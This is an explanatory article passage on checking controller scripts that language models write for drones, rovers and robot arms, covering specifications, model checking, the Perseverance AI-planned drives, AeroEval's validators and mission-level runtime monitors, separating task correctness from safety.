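# Verifying Controller Code Written by Language Models: Script Correctness and Mission Safety

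## How a language model's code comes to control a machine

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue text, so it can follow a question with an answer or a description of a task with computer code. Since 2022 researchers have used such models to program physical machines. A person types or speaks an instruction, and the model writes a program that flies a drone, drives a rover or moves a robot arm. A *script* is a program that the model writes to control a machine for one task. It usually consists of calls to a fixed set of commands, joined by conditions and loops.

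People use language models to write controller code mostly because it saves labour. *AeroGen* (Astu and Simmhan, 2026) describes a drone system that turns a mission description of 70 to 102 words of ordinary English into a complete program of 70 to 407 lines. Someone without training in robotics could not write such a program by hand, and probably could not read it critically either, so somebody or something else has to check it. What there is to check depends on the script's place in the machine's control system.

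### From the instruction to the motors

Suppose a farmer tells a drone: "Photograph the gate, the barn and the pond from ten metres up, then come home. Turn back early if the battery runs low." A language model with a list of the drone's commands might write this (the command names are invented, but real ones look much the same):

```python
drone.takeoff(altitude=10)            # 1
for place in [gate, barn, pond]:      # 2
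    if drone.battery() < 30:          # 3
        break                         # 4
    drone.fly_to(place, speed=2)      # 5
    drone.take_photo()                # 6
drone.fly_to(home, speed=2)           # 7
drone.land()                          # 8
```

Line 1 starts the propellers and lifts the drone to ten metres. Line 2 opens a loop that goes through the three places in order. Before each leg, line 3 reads the battery, and if less than 30 per cent of the charge remains, line 4 exits the loop. Otherwise, line 5 sends the drone to the next place at two metres per second and line 6 takes the photograph. After the last photograph or an early exit, line 7 brings the drone back to its starting point and line 8 lands it.

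The code that works out how to fly is outside these eight lines. The command `fly_to` belongs to a *command library*, a collection of functions that people wrote and tested beforehand. The library passes the destination to a *motion planner*, a program that works out a path to it, ideally one that avoids the trees. On a cheap drone, the planner may simply draw a straight line. The path goes to the *low-level controller*, which compares the drone's measured position and tilt with the intended ones, typically hundreds of times a second, and corrects the difference by changing the speed of each propeller's motor.

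The language model therefore works only at the top of the stack. Its script has no command for setting the speed of a single propeller and cannot easily make the drone tumble, but it can still send the drone to the wrong place in smooth, stable flight.

How much the model writes varies between systems. In AeroGen, it writes the whole mission as a Python program, including the choice of sensors and image-analysis software. In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planning system for spacecraft that approach one another in orbit, the model turns a command in ordinary language into only a partial mission configuration, and the planning layers fill in the waypoints and the duration of each phase. A shorter output leaves less of the model's work to check, but the mission then depends more on the planners.

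### When the model takes part

In the simplest arrangement, which AeroGen uses, the model writes the script before the mission and then plays no further part. People and programs can therefore read the script, analyse it and test it in a simulator before any motor starts. But the script can respond only to events for which it has a branch. For example, the eight-line script has no branch for a crane that has gone up beside the barn since the farmer drew the map.

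Other systems call the model again mid-mission, so when the drone reports the crane, the model writes a new script for the rest of the flight. The new script needs as much checking as the first, but the drone is already in the air. AeroGen took 64 seconds on average to write a program for one of its more complex missions, not counting any simulated test flight. In that time, a drone flying at two metres per second would cover 128 metres. It could hover instead, but that uses battery. Astu and Simmhan did not evaluate this kind of replanning.

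A model can also choose each action while the machine runs, without writing a script. *WayFinder* (2026) comes close to this. Its robot navigates by itself until a group of obstacles traps it. The system then sends the model a picture of the map, the robot's position and heading, and the waypoints (intermediate points on a route) that have already failed. The model replies with a strategy and one new waypoint. A checker in this position can examine only one step at a time, because there is no full plan in which to look for later mistakes.

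### From Code as Policies to present practice

Three works popularized the use of language models to write control scripts. *Code as Policies* (2022), by Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google, gave a code-writing model a few examples, each with an instruction written as a comment and the Python that carries it out. Given a new instruction, the model wrote new Python that called the robot's existing functions for seeing and moving. If the new code used a function that did not exist, the system prompted the model to write that function too. Because the model wrote ordinary Python, it could use loops and arithmetic, for example to turn "a little to the left" into a change in a coordinate.

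In *ProgPrompt* (2022), Singh and colleagues formatted the prompt like a program, with the available actions as import statements, the objects in the room as a list, and sample tasks as functions. The generated plans were an early case of scripts that include some of their own checks. They could contain assertions, such as a check that the robot is near the fridge before it opens the door, with a corrective action if it is not.

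A year later, Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues at Microsoft set out a working procedure in *ChatGPT for Robotics* (2023). An engineer defines a library of clearly named functions and describes them to the model. A person then reads the model's code or watches it run in a simulator, explains any errors to the model in plain language, and runs the code on the robot only when satisfied. This procedure depends on a person having time to check the code, and much of the later research tries to replace or support that person.

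Drone researchers adopted this pattern. Astu and Simmhan describe two earlier systems, GSCE and CLG. GSCE divided the prompt into guidelines, skills, constraints and examples. CLG ran each generated program in a simulator and returned the observed flight path to the model so that it could repair the code. Astu and Simmhan's own 2026 system uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both strong models of that year. Both did badly when prompted plainly, and Opus 4.8 wrote working programs for 35 per cent of the navigation tasks and for none of the five missions that combined flight with sensing and image analysis.

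AeroGen's programs succeeded more often when the prompt included details of the mission. The fixed part of the prompt contains the command signatures, the coordinate system, altitude limits and sample programs. The rest changes with the mission and describes the drone's battery and sensors, the available computers and image-recognition models, and the obstacles and permitted corridors. On the five harder missions, 8 per cent of runs succeeded with the fixed part alone, while all 25 succeeded with the full prompt. Removing only the description of the surroundings made the delivery mission fail, because a program written without a map of the obstacles cannot reliably avoid them.

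Most of the failures, then, happened because the model lacked facts rather than because it couldn't write code. That is encouraging, but it shifts the risk to the description of the world, which somebody has to keep up to date. Astu and Simmhan list outdated world models among the conditions they cannot vouch for, and they advise operators to keep pre-flight checks, geofences (virtual boundaries that the drone may not cross) and emergency stops.

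### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

The best-known use of the method outside a laboratory was on Mars, where NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates the rover Perseverance. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody can steer it live. Human rover planners normally plan a route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the whole route at once. Anthropic's model Claude supplied the waypoints for two drives along the rim of Jezero Crater, one of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and one of 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

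JPL's engineers set up the work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and gave it data and experience from years of driving. Claude used high-resolution pictures from orbit and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised the result and revised the waypoints.

Accounts differ on who turned this plan into Rover Markup Language, the XML-based language for rover commands. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude wrote the commands in that language. JPL does not mention the language, but its references to "the AI's instructions" and to the drive commands that the team processed afterwards are consistent with Anthropic's account. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) also credits the model with the conversion. Second-hand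 accounts that engineers converted the plan have no support from Anthropic or JPL. Claude most likely wrote the commands and JPL's engineers edited them, but this is not certain, because the direct evidence is Anthropic's statement about its own product.

Before transmission the team ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables (telemetry is the stream of measurements that a machine sends home). JPL says the run was meant to make sure that the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The difference matters because a command can be compatible with the software and still lead the rover into sand. The 500,000 figure counts variables, and neither organisation says how many drives were simulated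 or what range of ground conditions they covered.

The engineers then reviewed the plan and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Anthropic describes one of them, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Pictures from the rover's own cameras showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Anthropic says Claude had not seen those pictures. JPL states that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but JPL's detailed description lists only orbital images and elevation data, so Anthropic's account is probably accurate.

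Ground pictures have limits too. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a paper by JPL's robotic operations team, describes a hill that planners had judged simple because its slope was moderate and it looked harmless. The wheels had very little grip, and drive after drive stopped with a fault.

Claude was not aboard the rover, which used AutoNav, its own navigation software, to drive between waypoints. Astronomy therefore goes too far in reporting that the model "executed" the route. Steven Lee, the project manager, explains in The Straits Times' *NASA’s Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* that Perseverance takes stereo images of the terrain ahead, builds a three-dimensional map and selects the safest path towards a goal. JPL recorded this process on 10 December, and its *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows why the software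 picked one path over the alternatives. NASA's orbital picture of the same drive marks seven waypoints over 246 metres, leaving AutoNav to navigate gaps of roughly 35 to 40 metres. Neither organisation explains how these seven points relate to Claude's ten-metre segments.

AutoNav works within limits that people set. In its standard mode it avoids both the obstacles it detects and the *keep-out zones* that human planners mark in advance. In another mode the rover follows the path from Earth and ignores its own terrain images. Maimone and colleagues write that Perseverance has done over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, but their own table, which is the safer guide, puts 75 per cent of the distance in the standard mode and 23 per cent in the mode that ignores the images. In June 2025 the rover had already covered 411.7 metres in one Martian day, 403 of them in the standard autonomous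 mode, so what was new about the December drives was that a language model had written the waypoints.

A plan sent from Earth can also change the rover's onboard protections. In late 2024, the software that measures Perseverance's movement from camera images kept failing because the ground had so few features, and each series of failures stopped the drive. For the 3 December drive, the planners replaced the standard protection against such failures with a looser rule that required the measurement to succeed once every 20 metres. They had good reason to do this, because the rover's mechanical design allows it to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress. But a script with access to such commands can loosen safety limits, so anyone checking a script needs to know whether it changes any.

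No third AI-planned drive on Mars has been publicly reported. In October 2026, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team was exploring generative models that would propose routes for AutoNav (Verma, 2026). That wording suggests a trial, and the December drives are still only two successful runs, with experienced people involved at every stage.

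### Specifications, traces, tests and proofs

Research on checking scripts takes its vocabulary from software verification. A *specification* is a precise statement of what must or must not happen. The farmer's instruction, "Turn back early if the battery runs low", is too vague to be one because it doesn't say how low, so the 30 per cent in line 3 is the model's guess. "The drone never needs more charge than it has" would be precise enough.

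A *trace* is the recorded or predicted sequence of states in one execution. Suppose the legs to the gate, the barn and the pond use 15, 10 and 13 per cent of a full battery, including photographs, and the flight home from each would use 10, 15 and 20 per cent respectively. A flight that starts fully charged then has this trace, which satisfies the specification: gate with 85 per cent left, barn with 75, pond with 62, home with 42.

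*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about order and time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, chiefly G ("always from now on"), F ("at some point") and U ("until"). If Z means that the drone is inside a forbidden zone, then G ¬Z means that it never enters the zone. F *pond* means that it eventually reaches the pond. The formula (¬*barn*) U *gate* means that it visits the gate and stays away from the barn until then. Once someone has written a rule in this form, a program can check a trace against it without human judgement.

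To *test* a script is to run it, on the real machine or in a simulator, and check the trace. Suppose the farmer tries starting charges of 100, 80, 60 and 50 per cent, and the drone comes home every time. If it started at 55 per cent, it would reach the barn with exactly 30, pass the check in line 3, fly on to the pond and leave there with 17, less than the 20 it needs to get home. Only three whole-number starting charges fail (55, 56 and 57), so a sensible set of tests can miss them all.

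*Model checking* would find the fault by searching every possibility in a finite model of the system. With four places, 101 battery levels and a drone that is either in the air or on the ground, the model has 4 × 101 × 2 = 808 possible states. A computer can search them almost instantly and return a trace that breaks the specification. The method's weakness is that the number of states multiplies with each added drone or variable. Three such drones together have 808³ states, about 527 million, and a realistic model has far more variables than this one.

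An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") reaches the same answer without listing states. It decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together, and gives an example if they can. If *b* is the starting charge, the drone sets off for the pond when *b* − 25 ≥ 30, and it falls short of home when *b* − 25 − 13 − 20 < 0. Both hold when *b* is at least 55 and below 58, so the solver might answer *b* = 55. If the 30 in line 3 is changed to 33, the first constraint becomes *b* ≥ 58 while the second still requires *b* < 58, and the solver reports that no such number exists. Once it has given the same answer for the flights that turn back early, the results are a *proof* that no starting charge leads to a failure.

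Tests give weaker assurance, even when all of them pass. AeroGen succeeded in all 25 of its runs, but Astu and Simmhan calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate that extends down to 87 per cent, so the result is compatible with a failure in about one run in eight. The interval also applies only to repeated runs of the same five missions, and results on other missions might differ. JPL's digital twin is also a test in this sense, though a very detailed one.

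A proof covers every case in the model, but the model is a description of the world and can be wrong. The proof about the drone assumes that the flight home from the pond uses 20 per cent of the battery. If a headwind raises that to 25 per cent, a drone that takes off with 58 per cent comes down before it reaches home, even though the proof is still valid under its original assumption.

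## Why a correct script and a safe mission need separate checks

The proof about the farmer's drone covers only one rule, that the drone never needs more charge than it has. The proof would still hold if the script photographed the neighbour's barn instead of the farmer's. A script that photographs the right barn can still fly the drone into it. A generated script therefore needs one check that it does the task it was given and another that the mission is safe, because passing one is little evidence of passing the other.

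### Two properties of a trace

Both questions are about traces. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a *property* as a set of executions, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. What a script produces depends on its surroundings as well as its text. So let T(*s*, *e*) be the trace of script *s* in environment *e*, where the environment is everything that the script doesn't control, such as the wind, the obstacles and the true condition of the battery. Let *I* be the set of traces that do what the user intended, and *L* the set of traces that respect the machine's standing limits. The definitions are then short:

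- *Semantic correctness*: T(*s*, *e*) is in *I* for the situations that the user had in mind.
- *Safety*: T(*s*, *e*) is in *L* for every admitted environment *e*, meaning all conditions in which the operator allows the machine to run.

Some of the scripts a language model writes will be wrong, so a machine that runs them has to keep its traces in *L* in every admitted environment and for every script the model might write. Getting one script right cannot ensure this. The machine needs restrictions on what any script may command, or a guard that can overrule the script.

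*SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on robot task planning, makes the same distinction. A plan reaches its goal if the final state satisfies the goal condition, and it is safe if it respects every safety constraint. An empty plan usually meets the safety constraints but not the goal condition.

Alpern and Schneider also gave the word "safety" a technical meaning that differs from the everyday one. A *safety property* in their sense rules out some "bad thing" that, if it happens, happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. A *liveness property* requires some "good thing", which can still happen however long it has failed to appear. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The formula (¬*barn*) U *gate* combines the safety property that the drone must not visit the barn before the gate with the liveness property that it must visit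 the gate at some point. Visiting the barn first would violate that safety property but hurt nobody. The order of visits is part of the farmer's intent, while the ban on hitting the barn is a standing limit.

### One delivery, four flights

Suppose a customer orders one parcel for point A and another for point B. A is 400 metres east of the depot and B is 300 metres north of A, so the direct flight back from B is 500 metres and the whole trip is 1,200 metres. The drone can fly 1,500 metres on a full battery. Its operator always requires that it hit nothing and land at the depot with at least 300 metres of range left. With no obstacles on the route, the trip leaves exactly 300 metres.

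Now suppose the language model leaves B out of the script. The drone flies 800 metres, to A and back, and lands with 700 metres of range left. The parcel for B is still on board, but no collision sensor, geofence or battery alarm would react, because the flight stayed within every limit.

Next, suppose the script is complete but a new crane blocks the drone's route from B to the depot. The drone delivers both parcels and then flies into the crane. The customer has everything she ordered, so the trace is in *I*, but it is not in *L*.

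A collision guard that steers the drone around obstacles, whatever the script commands, can prevent the crash but use range that the drone must keep in reserve. Suppose the detour around the crane adds 60 metres. The drone delivers both parcels, but it flies 1,260 metres in all and lands with 240 metres of range left, which is less than the required reserve.

| Flight | Distance flown | Range left at the depot | Both parcels delivered | No collision | Reserve kept |
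|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script leaves out B | 800 m | 700 m | no | yes | yes |
| Full script, clear air | 1,200 m | 300 m | yes | yes | yes |
| Full script, crane, no guard | ends at the crane | none: never lands there | yes | no | no |
| Full script, crane, collision guard | 1,260 m | 240 m | yes | yes | no |

Avoiding the crane is a matter of *platform-level safety*, which covers immediate physical harm such as a collision or loss of control. Keeping the reserve is a matter of *mission-level safety*, which covers limits that must hold throughout the mission, such as forbidden zones and maximum altitudes. A guard can usually predict a collision from where the drone is and where it will be in a few seconds, but to check the reserve it has to add up the distance over the rest of the flight. When the drone leaves B, it has 800 metres of range but needs 860, made up of 560 to get home around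 the crane and 300 in reserve. Returning through A would take 700 metres and leave even less in reserve. The drone can therefore no longer get home with its reserve intact, even though it is still flying normally.

At A, the drone still had 1,100 metres of range and could have flown straight home, landing with 700 metres left. Deciding to do so would have required knowing about the crane by then and calculating how much range the remaining route would use. The resulting flight, from the depot to A and back, would have the same trace as the flight produced by the script that omitted B. Turning back would be a sensible decision, whereas omitting B is a script error, but B doesn't receive its parcel in either case. A flight can therefore end safely without completing its task, and when the surroundings change, there may be no script that can achieve both.

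On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, Amazon's ground crews scanned the area at about 6:58 that morning and found no obstacles. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone struck it at 9:49 on a planned route about 200 feet above the ground, and the second arrived while the crane operator was still looking into the first impact. The published accounts mention no language model.

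Amazon said it was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology" and added inspections for moving obstructions, Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reports. The statement is defensible if it means that the drones flew the route they had, which was clear at 6:58. It is weak as a claim about safety, because mobile cranes are common in commercial districts, and an operator who flies there has to include them in the admitted environments.

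In 2026, another Amazon drone delivered a bottle of shampoo to a garden near Detroit and then crashed. As it climbed away, it caught a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on the garage next door, according to WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. A check of the delivery alone would have recorded a success.

Many robotics benchmarks work like that checker. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated arm that has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle leans against the can. When the arm takes the can, the bottle falls, but the usual test counts a success because the can is on the plate. *SafeStage* calls this "unsafe success". Its 97 simulated tasks record completion and safety separately, so the overall success rate can be split into safe and unsafe parts. Learned policies that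 move the arm directly, without a script, frequently committed violations in the tasks they completed. The paper also warns against reading a low violation rate on its own, since a robot that rarely acts will commit few violations.

### Why one combined check is not enough

A trace that is in both *I* and *L* is correct and safe, and a program could test for both at once. This works well enough for one recorded flight. It doesn't work when somebody wants to rely on the result, because the two requirements have different authors, cover different situations and need different evidence.

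The customer decides what goes to A and B. Her wishes change with every order, and she may express them vaguely. The operator, the manufacturer and the aviation authority set the limits, which apply to every flight and which the customer cannot waive. If a language model derived both the script and the limits from her instruction, a single misreading could make both wrong. Keeping the limits separate also lets someone review them carefully once, before any order arrives.

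They need that review because people get limits wrong too. At a holiday drone show in Orlando in 2024, a drone struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that US accident investigators found the flight area was 59 feet out of position, closer to the spectators, and that the pilot had not updated the geofence before take-off. A misplaced geofence protects the wrong area even if the drones obey it. The company now requires independent verification of each show's settings and locks them before the flight. Neither measure would make sense for a customer's delivery order.

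The requirements also differ in how much they cover. The delivery script has to be right only for this order, under roughly the conditions the customer imagined. Those conditions can include a few alternatives. For example, the farmer's instruction to "turn back early if the battery runs low" requires one behaviour on a full battery and another on a weak one. The safety limits must also hold for next week's order, and for a crane at any point on the route. One successful flight is good evidence that the script visits A and B, but poor evidence that the drone would stay within the limits wherever a crane stood, because the flight samples only one of a very large number of environments.

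The two checks also need different evidence. The drone can check its limits in flight because its instruments measure distance, altitude and charge. Those instruments can't detect that the customer wanted a parcel at B, so a person has to supply that fact, either by reading the script or by writing the intent in a form that a program can check.

Proofs divide the same way, at least for the core of each requirement, because safety and liveness properties need different techniques, as Alpern and Schneider point out. A safety proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. In the delivery, it could be "remaining range minus distance home is at least 300 metres". The difference is 700 metres at A and exactly 300 at B in clear air. An invariant alone cannot show that the drone delivers anything, so a liveness proof uses a quantity that decreases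 with progress and cannot decrease forever, such as the number of parcels still on board.

A monitor that can only stop the drone also cannot ensure that it reaches B. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* proved in 2000 that a monitor which watches a program and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties in the technical sense. Such a monitor must decide from what has happened so far. A drone that has not yet reached B may still get there, so there is no point at which the monitor should step in, and halting the drone would not deliver the parcel.

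Schneider's theorem is about computer security and applies imperfectly to drones. He notes that a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either, such as a deadline, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. Similarly, making a drone stop and hover does not preserve its battery reserve, because hovering uses charge.

Combining guards is harder on a drone for a related reason. In Schneider's analysis, a program running under several halting monitors obeys all their rules, because forbidding one more execution can never break a safety property. But a drone's collision guard also substitutes a movement of its own, which may break another guard's rule, as the 60-metre detour did.

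*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) describes a purer case of the same conflict. One guard keeps a simulated surveillance drone away from the boundary of its area, while another keeps it away from a second drone that constantly chases it. When the chaser approaches near the boundary, the two guards can require incompatible movements. The paper proposes temporarily loosening the requirements, for instance by letting the chaser come five times closer than normal. That may be the best available choice, but somebody has to decide in advance how far each limit can be loosened, and the customer's instruction doesn't help with that decision.

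### AeroEval's checks on text and flight

*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) measured how much checks on a program's text can miss. The system takes drone programs from AeroGen, an earlier generator by two of the same researchers, and puts each one through a validator, a simulated flight and then a second validator.

The *Code Validator* checks the program's text. A parser looks for syntax errors, a lookup against the drone's command library catches invented commands, and a language model judges whether the calls come in a workable order. The model also checks whether the program includes every phase the mission description requests, such as the return to the depot. A program that passes then runs in a physics simulator, which records the drone's position, heading and hovering time.

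The *Trajectory Validator* checks that record. For simple navigation tasks with a known path, it compares the flight with the path point by point and allows two metres of error. The harder missions have many acceptable paths, so a language model judges the flight instead. It receives the list of positions, the mission description and a written account of the obstacles and permitted corridors. It has no geometry software, so it must work out from the text whether a line between two points crosses a building. When either validator rejects a program, it returns a diagnosis, and the generator writes a new version that starts again at the Code Validator.

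Astu and colleagues tested the system on five missions: a delivery with several stops, a farm survey, a cable inspection, a radio tower inspection, and a search for a target that the drone then tracks. They tried each validator alone and both together, running each version ten times on each mission with at most three rewrites per run. The success rate was 44 per cent with the Code Validator alone, 56 per cent with the Trajectory Validator alone, and 88 per cent with both.

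Errors remained when either check was left out. Without a check on the flight, 8 of the 10 delivery runs ended with a program that passed every check on its text but flew the drone into a building. All 10 farm surveys began at the wrong edge of the field, and all 10 tower inspections flew at the wrong height or left gaps in the coverage. Without a check on the text, 4 of the 10 search missions contained invalid commands, and 8 of the 10 tower inspections still had the wrong height or spacing.

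The experiment compares evidence from text with evidence from flight, not a correctness check with a safety check. Hitting a building, which is unsafe, and starting a survey at the wrong edge, which is only incorrect, were both faults that appeared only in flight. The Trajectory Validator gives a single verdict covering both kinds of fault, so nobody can divide the 88 per cent into separate rates for correctness and safety.

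In the main experiment, Astu and colleagues allowed up to 15 attempts per run. Of the 293 programs generated, 151 passed the Code Validator and 48 passed every check. The other 103 programs that passed the validator, about two thirds, failed in simulated flight, 64 of them in the tower inspection. The cable inspection and the search mission had no such failures, so the value of a simulated flight depends heavily on how much geometry the mission involves.

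The paper also gives 44 as the number of accepted programs. That is the number of runs that ended in an acceptance, and the two counts should match because a run should stop at its first accepted program. However, the breakdown by mission lists 13 accepted delivery programs from 10 runs and 9 accepted farm surveys from 8 successful runs, which brings the total to 48. The count of 103 programs that passed the text checks and failed later is consistent with 48. The difference changes the acceptance rate only from 15 to 16 per cent, but it leaves some doubt about how the programs were counted.

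There are larger reasons for caution about the 88 per cent. A run counts as a success when AeroEval's own validators accept a program, so the figure measures how often the system accepts its own programs. The 44 per cent for the text checks seems to be measured differently. The 28 failures that Astu and colleagues describe all happened in flight and account exactly for the other 56 per cent, so someone or something must have judged those flights after the Code Validator had approved the programs. Astu and colleagues do not say who or what did.

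Each of the three versions also generated its own first scripts, so none of the comparisons applies two validators to the same script. With 50 runs per version, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 56 and 88 per cent, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The full system reached 88 per cent both in the comparison, where it had four attempts per run, and in the main experiment, where it had 15. It should have done clearly worse with only four, because in the main experiment the tower inspection took 12.8 attempts on average and the delivery took 6. The paper does not explain why the two figures match. If the comparison uses the figure from the main experiment, it overstates how well the full system performs with four attempts.

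The judge can also accept unsafe flights. Astu and colleagues had experts label 15 recorded flights, 12 of them bad and 3 good. The Trajectory Validator accepted all the good ones and 3 of the bad ones, a false acceptance rate of 25 per cent. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 53 per cent. Even 9 per cent would be high for a final safety check, and the risk grows with repeated attempts because each new program is another chance to accept a bad one. Asking the model again helps little, since it gave the same verdict three times in a row on 14 of the 15 flights. OpenAI's o3-mini both wrote and judged the programs in these tests, and Astu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared model may make the same error in both roles.

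They rightly conclude that the language model cannot provide assurance on its own. The navigation tasks give firmer evidence for checking in stages, because there the flight is assessed by a numerical comparison instead of by the model. AeroEval completed 19 of the 20 tasks and the earlier system CLG completed 11, though CLG did complete the one task AeroEval failed.

On the harder missions, AeroGen without AeroEval succeeded in 17 of 50 runs (34 per cent) with o3-mini and 21 of 50 (42 per cent) with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding AeroEval raised these to 44 and 47 runs. The rates without AeroEval are far below the 100 per cent that Astu and Simmhan had reported for AeroGen with its full prompt. The choice of model and an obstacle setting that changed from run to run may each account for part of the drop. Even with the same generator, a success rate measured on one set of missions and surroundings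 evidently doesn't carry over to another.

Three accepted programs also flew a small real drone in an open field, once each, after an expert had reviewed them, and all three worked. An open field is an easy environment. AeroEval's acceptance covers only the mission and surroundings in the simulator, and Astu and colleagues claim no more than that. In the delivery example, it can show that the drone visits A and B and avoids the crane on the map, but a guard has to deal during the flight with any crane put up after the simulation.

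### Watching the mission as well as the machine

Most guards of that kind check for collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) used a simulated car on a busy road to test cases where the car stays safe from moment to moment but its commands cause the mission to fail. Platform safety meant keeping enough distance from other vehicles, enough time before any collision and enough room to the edge of the road. The mission was to pass required checkpoints and reach a goal while avoiding restricted regions and staying within a fuel budget.

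The researchers deliberately corrupted the high-level commands that a planner issued to the car. Some faults made the car miss a checkpoint, others sent it towards a restricted region, and others delayed it until the remaining budget was too small to finish. All of these faults could occur without a collision.

The proposed monitor examines each command before the car obeys it. It predicts the car's position and the progress of the mission several steps ahead, and it rejects the command if any predicted step is unsafe or makes the mission impossible to complete. A fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Tsai and Hariri compared this monitor with five alternatives in 108 simulated drives each:

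| Protection | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-region violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Platform monitor that looks ahead | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Simplex, which switches to a trusted simple controller | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Mission monitor, current state only | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
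| Mission monitor that looks ahead | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The zeros for the three platform monitors follow almost by definition, because these monitors receive no information about checkpoints, restricted regions or fuel and so could not have detected a mission fault. The result is still a useful reminder to buyers that a collision-avoidance system does not necessarily protect the mission. With ORCA, the car entered restricted regions somewhat more often than with no protection. That would fit the example of the detour around the crane, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

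The mission monitor that checks only the current state against the mission's rules detected faults at a rate of 0.41, yet the car completed no more missions than with no monitor. It also called the fallback controller about 30 times per drive, compared with about 5 times for the version that predicts future states. By the time a rule is broken, it is often too late to save the mission, as when the drone detects the crane only after leaving B. The car completed just over half of its missions with predictions of one or two steps and 72 per cent with four steps, but longer predictions added almost nothing.

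Looking ahead can cause false alarms. In drives without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8 per cent of the commands that were fine, and each such rejection slows the car unnecessarily.

The rise from 0.44 to 0.73 reflects more than safety, because Tsai and Hariri's mission feasibility combines checkpoints, which belong to the task, with restricted regions, which are a safety limit. The fuel budget links the two because it limits how long a skipped checkpoint can still be reached, and a monitor can predict when the remaining fuel will no longer be enough. Restricted-region violations are the clearest mission-level safety measure in the experiment. The look-ahead monitor roughly halved them, from 0.31 to 0.15, but many remained.

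Of the 30 drives that still failed with the look-ahead monitor, 24 involved a failure of platform safety, even though the monitor checks for that too. Rejecting a bad command helps only if the vehicle has a better alternative. In all 30 drives, the fallback controller had already taken over but could not rescue the drive, often because traffic was dense.

A rule-based planner, not a language model, produced all of these commands, and the researchers placed the faults near checkpoints, region boundaries and fuel bottlenecks, where they would do damage. A small additional trial, with 36 drives per method, used a driving policy that had learned by trial and error. The policy completed 28 per cent of missions without a monitor, 25 per cent with a platform monitor and 75 per cent with the mission monitor. The mission monitor therefore helped with more than one planner, but the experiment cannot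 show how often a language model would make such mistakes, or whether it would make these particular ones.

A language model could also make a mistake that this monitor cannot catch. The researchers wrote the list of checkpoints and restricted regions that the monitor uses. If a model wrote that list from a customer's instruction and left out B, the monitor would not flag a flight that went only to A and back.

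## Turning an instruction into something that can be checked

Every check compares a script or a flight with a specification, but the user supplied only a sentence, which has to be translated into a specification first. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which covers robots that plan from temporal logic, claims correctness only relative to the translated specification, its *grounding* (the link between a word such as "yard" and an actual place) and the model of the robot's actions. Somebody has to inspect the translation to find out whether the specification matches what the user meant.

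### One sentence as a formula

Suppose an engineer tells a drone, "Inspect the tower, then return, and stay out of the yard." The translator first chooses *atomic propositions*, basic statements that are true or false at each moment. Three are enough here. *t* means the drone is inspecting the tower, *h* means it is at home, and *y* means it is in the yard. The translator then adds the operators one at a time.

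- "Inspect the tower" becomes F *t*: at some point, the drone inspects the tower.
- "Then return" goes inside that F, which gives F(*t* ∧ F *h*), where ∧ means "and". At some point the drone inspects the tower, and from that point on it eventually gets home.
- "Stay out of the yard" becomes G ¬*y*: at every moment, the drone is outside the yard.

The whole instruction is F(*t* ∧ F *h*) ∧ G ¬*y*. This formula depends on decisions that the instruction's original wording leaves open, such as whether the air above the yard counts as the yard and whether one photograph from 50 metres counts as an inspection.

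A wrong formula can look just as reasonable. Here are three:

- **Omitted condition:** F(*t* ∧ F *h*) leaves out the yard.
- **Wrong order:** F(*h* ∧ F *t*) ∧ G ¬*y* requires the drone to be at home and later at the tower. It starts at home, so it never has to come back.
- **Trivially true:** G(*t* → F *h*) ∧ G ¬*y* means that whenever the drone inspects the tower, it gets home afterwards. An if-then statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so a drone that never takes off satisfies this formula.

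| Flight | Correct formula | Yard omitted | Order reversed | Trivially true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
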